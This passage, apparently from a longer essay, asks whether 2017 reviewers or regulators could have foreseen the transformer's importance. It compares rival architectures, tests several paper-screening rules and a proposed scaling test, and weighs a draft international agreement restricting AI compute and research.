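| Trains translation models more cheaply | Supported | Supported, and easy to check with free code | Supported, but the saving was smaller than it had seemed |
| Will replace recurrent networks in language work | Plausible for translation, open elsewhere | More likely for translation, open elsewhere | Mixed evidence for translation, favourable for pretraining |
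| Advantage grows with scale | No evidence | Weak evidence against | No direct test |
| Will lead to general-purpose systems | Speculation | Speculation with a few hints | First small signs |

Even in 2020, *The Scaling Hypothesis* said that its author knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively what GPT-3 would be able to do. The essay also lists ways training on text prediction might have failed. It might have needed more text than exists, impossibly large models, or a different architecture for abstract reasoning. A reviewer in 2017 could not have ruled out any of these.

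The essay's author thinks that recurrent networks "probably would've worked" too, at greater expense, and that the missing piece was the willingness to pay for a very large model. If so, a reviewer could have correctly predicted general-purpose language systems and still rated the transformer paper as a modest contribution to them.

### How much the signals were worth

Three features of the paper suggested that it would have a large impact. The most important was parallel training, because it let the design benefit from every increase in the number and speed of chips. The network also had few parts specific to translation, as the parsing test showed, and its inventors planned to use it for images, audio and video.

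But rival designs shared most of these features. In *Neural Machine Translation in Linear Time*, Kalchbrenner, Espeholt and colleagues (2016) introduced ByteNet, a convolutional network from Google DeepMind. They wanted a network that computes in parallel, connects distant words by short paths, and has a running time that grows only in proportion to the length of the text. Vaswani and colleagues judged their design by nearly the same standards eight months later. ByteNet was better on running time, since the computation required for full self-attention grows with the square of the length.

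In 2017 ByteNet also had a result in language modelling, which the transformer lacked. It predicted Wikipedia text one character at a time with an average uncertainty of 1.31 bits per character, compared with 1.34 for the best LSTM variant in Kalchbrenner and colleagues' comparison. A reviewer judging in June 2017 which architecture future language models would use had more direct evidence for ByteNet than for the transformer.

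Gehring, Auli and colleagues at Facebook argued for a convolutional encoder in *A Convolutional Encoder Model for Neural Machine Translation* (2016), on the same grounds of parallel computation and short paths. Their complete system, ConvS2S, came out a month before the transformer. In *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2017), they reported that it beat Google's 2016 system by 0.5 BLEU on German and 1.6 on French, and translated about ten times as fast. They also set a record on Romanian, tested the network on summarization, and released their code.

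*Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer et al., 2017) used a mixture of up to thousands of experts. Only a few run at a time, so a model can gain parameters without a matching increase in arithmetic. Of these designs, this one came with the most explicit argument about making models larger.

A reviewer who was sure that ByteNet, ConvS2S or the transformer would replace recurrent networks, but could not tell which, would have given the transformer a one-in-three chance. Its lead in German translation was a reason to raise that estimate, and recurrent networks might still have caught up, which was a reason to lower it.

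The transformer's lead of about 2 BLEU was an unusually large step in translation, judged against an earlier advance. In 2015, *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, by Luong, Pham and Manning, reported an ensemble that beat the best existing system by 1.0 BLEU, half the transformer's gain. The paper also reported a gain of 5.0 BLEU from adding attention to networks without it, but those networks were much weaker than the systems the transformer beat. The transformer's lead in translation was still no evidence of how it would perform on other tasks.

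A new combination of known parts can matter a great deal, as the transformer and GPT-1 both did. Reviewer 1 thought none of the transformer's parts strikingly novel, but this was also weak evidence that its impact would be modest. A reasonable reviewer would have ranked the paper among the most promising of the year, without a strong reason to consider the transformer more dangerous than rival designs.

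### Four screening rules

A regulator in 2017 could have used simple rules instead of asking reviewers for an overall forecast. Such rules can be tested on the transformer, ByteNet, ConvS2S, the mixture of experts and the MultiModel, another Google design. *One Model To Learn Them All* (2017) presented the MultiModel in the same month that the transformer appeared. This single network could caption and categorise images, and translate and parse sentences. It did not set records, but it beat many recent models built for one task.

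With hindsight, a good rule should flag the transformer and the mixture of experts, because many large language models now use them. ByteNet, ConvS2S and the MultiModel count as false alarms, because later general-purpose models did not adopt their designs.

| Flag a paper if | Catches | Misses | Wrongly flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its stated task is general-purpose AI | None | Transformer, mixture of experts | MultiModel |
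| It needs at most a fifth of the training compute of Google's 2016 system | Transformer | Mixture of experts | None with published costs |
| Its method is general or works on several tasks | Transformer, mixture of experts | None | ByteNet, ConvS2S, MultiModel |
| Its lead over a recurrent network grows in a test at several sizes | Probably the transformer, possibly the mixture of experts | Unknown | Unknown, since nobody published such tests of ByteNet, ConvS2S or the MultiModel |

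Screening papers by their stated task works worst. "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that mattered most, would have passed because it was honestly presented as work on translation. A researcher could also avoid the rule by choosing a narrow task to report.

Screening papers by how much compute they save looks best, but mostly by luck. On the published figures, the base transformer needed a seventh of the compute of Google's 2016 system on German. ConvS2S cut compute by a factor of 2.4 on German but not at all on French, and the mixture of experts cut it by a factor of about 1.2 on both. If the regulator had chosen ConvS2S as the baseline, the base transformer's saving on German would have been a factor of 2.9, and the paper would have passed. A year later, after Chen and colleagues had improved the recurrent network, the saving in arithmetic had practically disappeared. The rule would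 then have cleared the transformer just as GPT-1 was showing its wider use.

Screening by generality catches both important designs, but it also flags everything else. The result for the transformer also depends on which version of the paper is used. The proceedings version by Vaswani and colleagues lacks the parsing test, so the support for generality comes from the design itself and a hopeful passage about future plans, which many papers have.

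These five designs can't show how many false alarms a rule would produce among the conference's 3,240 submissions. Also, three are on the list because Vaswani and colleagues thought them important enough to compare with the transformer.

Calling ByteNet and ConvS2S false alarms is also questionable, because both probably contributed to the transformer. Vaswani and colleagues cited ConvS2S for learned position vectors and as an example of the encoder-decoder attention they used. They also thanked Nal Kalchbrenner, ByteNet's lead author, for "inspiration". If a regulator had held back both papers, the transformer might have come later. Someone who wants to slow AI progress could fairly count that delay as a success of the broad rule.

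### A scaling test on 2017 hardware

A required test at several sizes would have addressed the claim about scale directly, and it was affordable. The Baidu group behind *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* had worked out most of the method. They trained on random portions of a data set, each about twice as large as the one before, and searched for the best model size at each step. A comparison of a transformer with an LSTM could have used fixed amounts of compute instead:

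1. Choose a large body of ordinary text, such as the 38 GB of product reviews behind the sentiment neuron.
2. Set budgets of $10^{16}$, $10^{17}$ and $10^{18}$ FLOP.
3. For each budget and each design, train 20 models of different sizes and learning rates, and keep the best.
4. Plot the best errors against compute for each design and compare the slopes.

The total is

$$2 \times 20 \times (10^{16}+10^{17}+10^{18}) \approx 4.4 \times 10^{19}\ \text{FLOP},$$

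about twice what it took to train the big transformer once. At the speed that Vaswani and colleagues assumed for their machine with eight GPUs, the test would take about a week. If the recurrent networks kept the GPUs only half as busy, it would take ten days. Adding a budget of $10^{19}$ FLOP would raise this to about 100 days, or 2.2 years of GPU time. The Baidu group had used about 50.

Later measurements by Gundlach and colleagues suggest what such a test might have found. They measured exponents of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.089 for a transformer with 2017 techniques. If these held, the LSTM's reducible error would grow relative to the transformer's by about 5 percent for every tenfold increase in compute, or about 10 percent between $10^{16}$ and $10^{18}$ FLOP. The transformer's gain in compute efficiency would roughly triple as the LSTM's budget rose a hundredfold.

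The Baidu group could detect that its language models got about 1.5 percent worse when it went from two LSTM layers to four, so a change of 10 percent should have been visible. But the group also found that larger models were harder to train well and needed new batch sizes and learning rates. If a laboratory tuned its small LSTMs more carefully than its large ones, the transformer's lead would appear to grow with model size even if it did not.

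The test could also have missed a real effect. LSTMs fall behind transformers mainly on the later tokens of a passage, as Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020. Translation data, which comes in single sentences, would hide most of that difference, and so would the Billion Word Dataset that the Baidu group used, because its sentences are in random order. The gap might also have been much smaller against a recurrent network that used the transformer's own techniques, like the one Chen and colleagues built in 2018, than against a plain LSTM. A regulator would have had to choose the text, the passage length and the comparison model in advance, and in 2017 nobody knew which of these choices mattered.

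Even a clear result would have been poor evidence that the trend would continue to the scale of GPT-3, which used 300,000 times as much compute as the largest run in the ten-day version of the test. The test would have covered only two orders of magnitude, and GPT-3 was more than five beyond that. The test also would not have shown that lower prediction error brings new abilities, since the evidence for that came with GPT-2 and GPT-3.

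The regulator would also have had to keep the test results confidential, because publishing a result that favoured the transformer would have shown every laboratory what to build. *The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener's view that the one atomic secret worth keeping was that a bomb was possible, because a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is "already some 50% of his way" there. Confidentiality would have been difficult, since the laboratory running the test would have had the most to gain from the results.

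### The draft agreement on superintelligence

Most proposals to limit AI development start with compute, which inspectors can count. One draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would impose a moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrows principles from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. A cap on training runs wouldn't require anyone to judge the importance of a research paper.

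The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, also wants to restrict research. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) argues that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full draft. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and monitors those above $10^{22}$. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in monitored facilities.

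The compute limits alone would not have restricted the transformer. Training its big version took about 1/430 of the compute at which monitoring begins, and training GPT-1 took about 1/120. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could reach $10^{22}$ FLOP in 7.3 days. At that speed, they could train the big transformer in 24 minutes and run the longer version of the scaling test in about half a day. An equally important design could therefore be developed on hardware that nobody monitors.

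The draft's research rules cover four kinds of work:

- better methods of training general-purpose AI that would greatly raise its abilities or "dramatically reduce the computational resources required"
- ways of training outside monitored facilities or avoiding the compute limits
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international office would sort restricted research into a controlled category, which governments would monitor, and a prohibited one. It could change the definitions as the field changes. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain unrestricted if it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities".

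The draft screening rules combine criteria for compute savings and generality with an exemption based partly on a paper's stated task. Applied to the transformer paper in June 2017, they would probably have led to the wrong answer. Translation is a specific application, and a reviewer could not have told at the time whether the paper also advanced general capabilities.

The draft would work better today because general-purpose models now exist. Testing a new design on one is clearly restricted research, whether or not the design turns out to matter. The office would restrict all such research, so it would not have to pick out the few important papers in advance.

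### For and against a broad restriction

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argue that it is necessary here because better algorithms would gradually make the limits on compute ineffective. They say the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a run at the monitoring threshold of $10^{22}$ FLOP could match a present-day run of $10^{24}$ after a little over four years. Eventually ordinary consumer computers would become dangerous, and governments would have to monitor those or give up.

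They also worry about sudden jumps and give the transformer as an example, citing Ho and colleagues' estimate that it cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of progress. A regulator has time to adjust the thresholds when progress is steady, but may get little warning of a jump. The transformer's reception supports this concern, since even its admirers in 2017 expected mainly better translation and a useful component. Their third concern is a new approach to AI that needs far less compute than neural networks do now.

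Gundlach and colleagues found that the largest gains appeared only as developers used more compute, which weakens the argument from steady progress. If that is right, a cap on compute would also slow the progress that threatens to undermine it, and the thresholds could fall more slowly than threefold a year. A defender of the draft can reply that a cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP still leaves plenty of room for gains that grow with scale. The next important design might also work best on small machines.

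Another objection is that officials can't reliably separate dangerous research from harmless work, a difficulty Scher (2025) acknowledged in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* Nuclear secrecy, one of the draft's precedents, was easier to apply. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted all data on making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material for power, unless a commission released the data. Officials can usually tell whether a document is about fissionable material, but in 2017 they had no comparable way to recognise research on general-purpose AI. Even if the law had restricted every AI paper by default, an official with the evidence available in June 2017 would probably have released the transformer paper.

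A broader category avoids some of these mistakes but holds back more useful work. A 2017 ban on new network designs for language would have covered the transformer and its rivals, along with improvements to translation and search that people use every day. Scher and colleagues hope to keep most such benefits by exempting specific applications. The transformer is a hard case for this approach because the same design improved translation and made GPT-3 possible.

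A restriction's breadth also affects how long it would delay progress. If a regulator had suppressed only the transformer paper, researchers working on ByteNet, ConvS2S or self-attention might have reached something similar within a few years. A ban that also covered those projects would have closed off the obvious alternatives, so it would have caused a longer delay and done more harm to ordinary research.

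To enforce the draft, governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. But a watch list would not necessarily have included all of the transformer's inventors. Shazeer was an obvious name, but Gomez was an undergraduate intern. The draft also provides a secure way to report accidental discoveries, which would help only if the discoverers recognised what they had found.

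Critics may fear that such powers would serve an authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues accept that risk but consider the alternative worse, because a superintelligence that obeyed its owners could give between one and ten people unrivalled power. Their argument is more convincing to someone who thinks superintelligence is likely without an agreement. Someone who expects slow progress will see a definite loss of freedom in exchange for protection against a remote danger.

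A government could also start with smaller steps and restrict research only when the danger becomes clearer. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related proposal, advises against this because the situation may not become much clearer before it is too late. The transformer's history partly supports that advice, because clear evidence of its importance came with GPT-2 and GPT-3, two to three years after anyone could download the code. But those years passed without a catastrophe, and regulators could still have acted on the large models in 2020, when they were expensive and few.

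Reviewers cannot be relied on to find the important papers, so the strongest case for a broad restriction rests on how dangerous further progress would be. Anyone who accepts that case still has to decide what to do about specific applications. If a group today invented a much better network for translating text and tested it only on translation, the draft's exemption would probably let them publish it.
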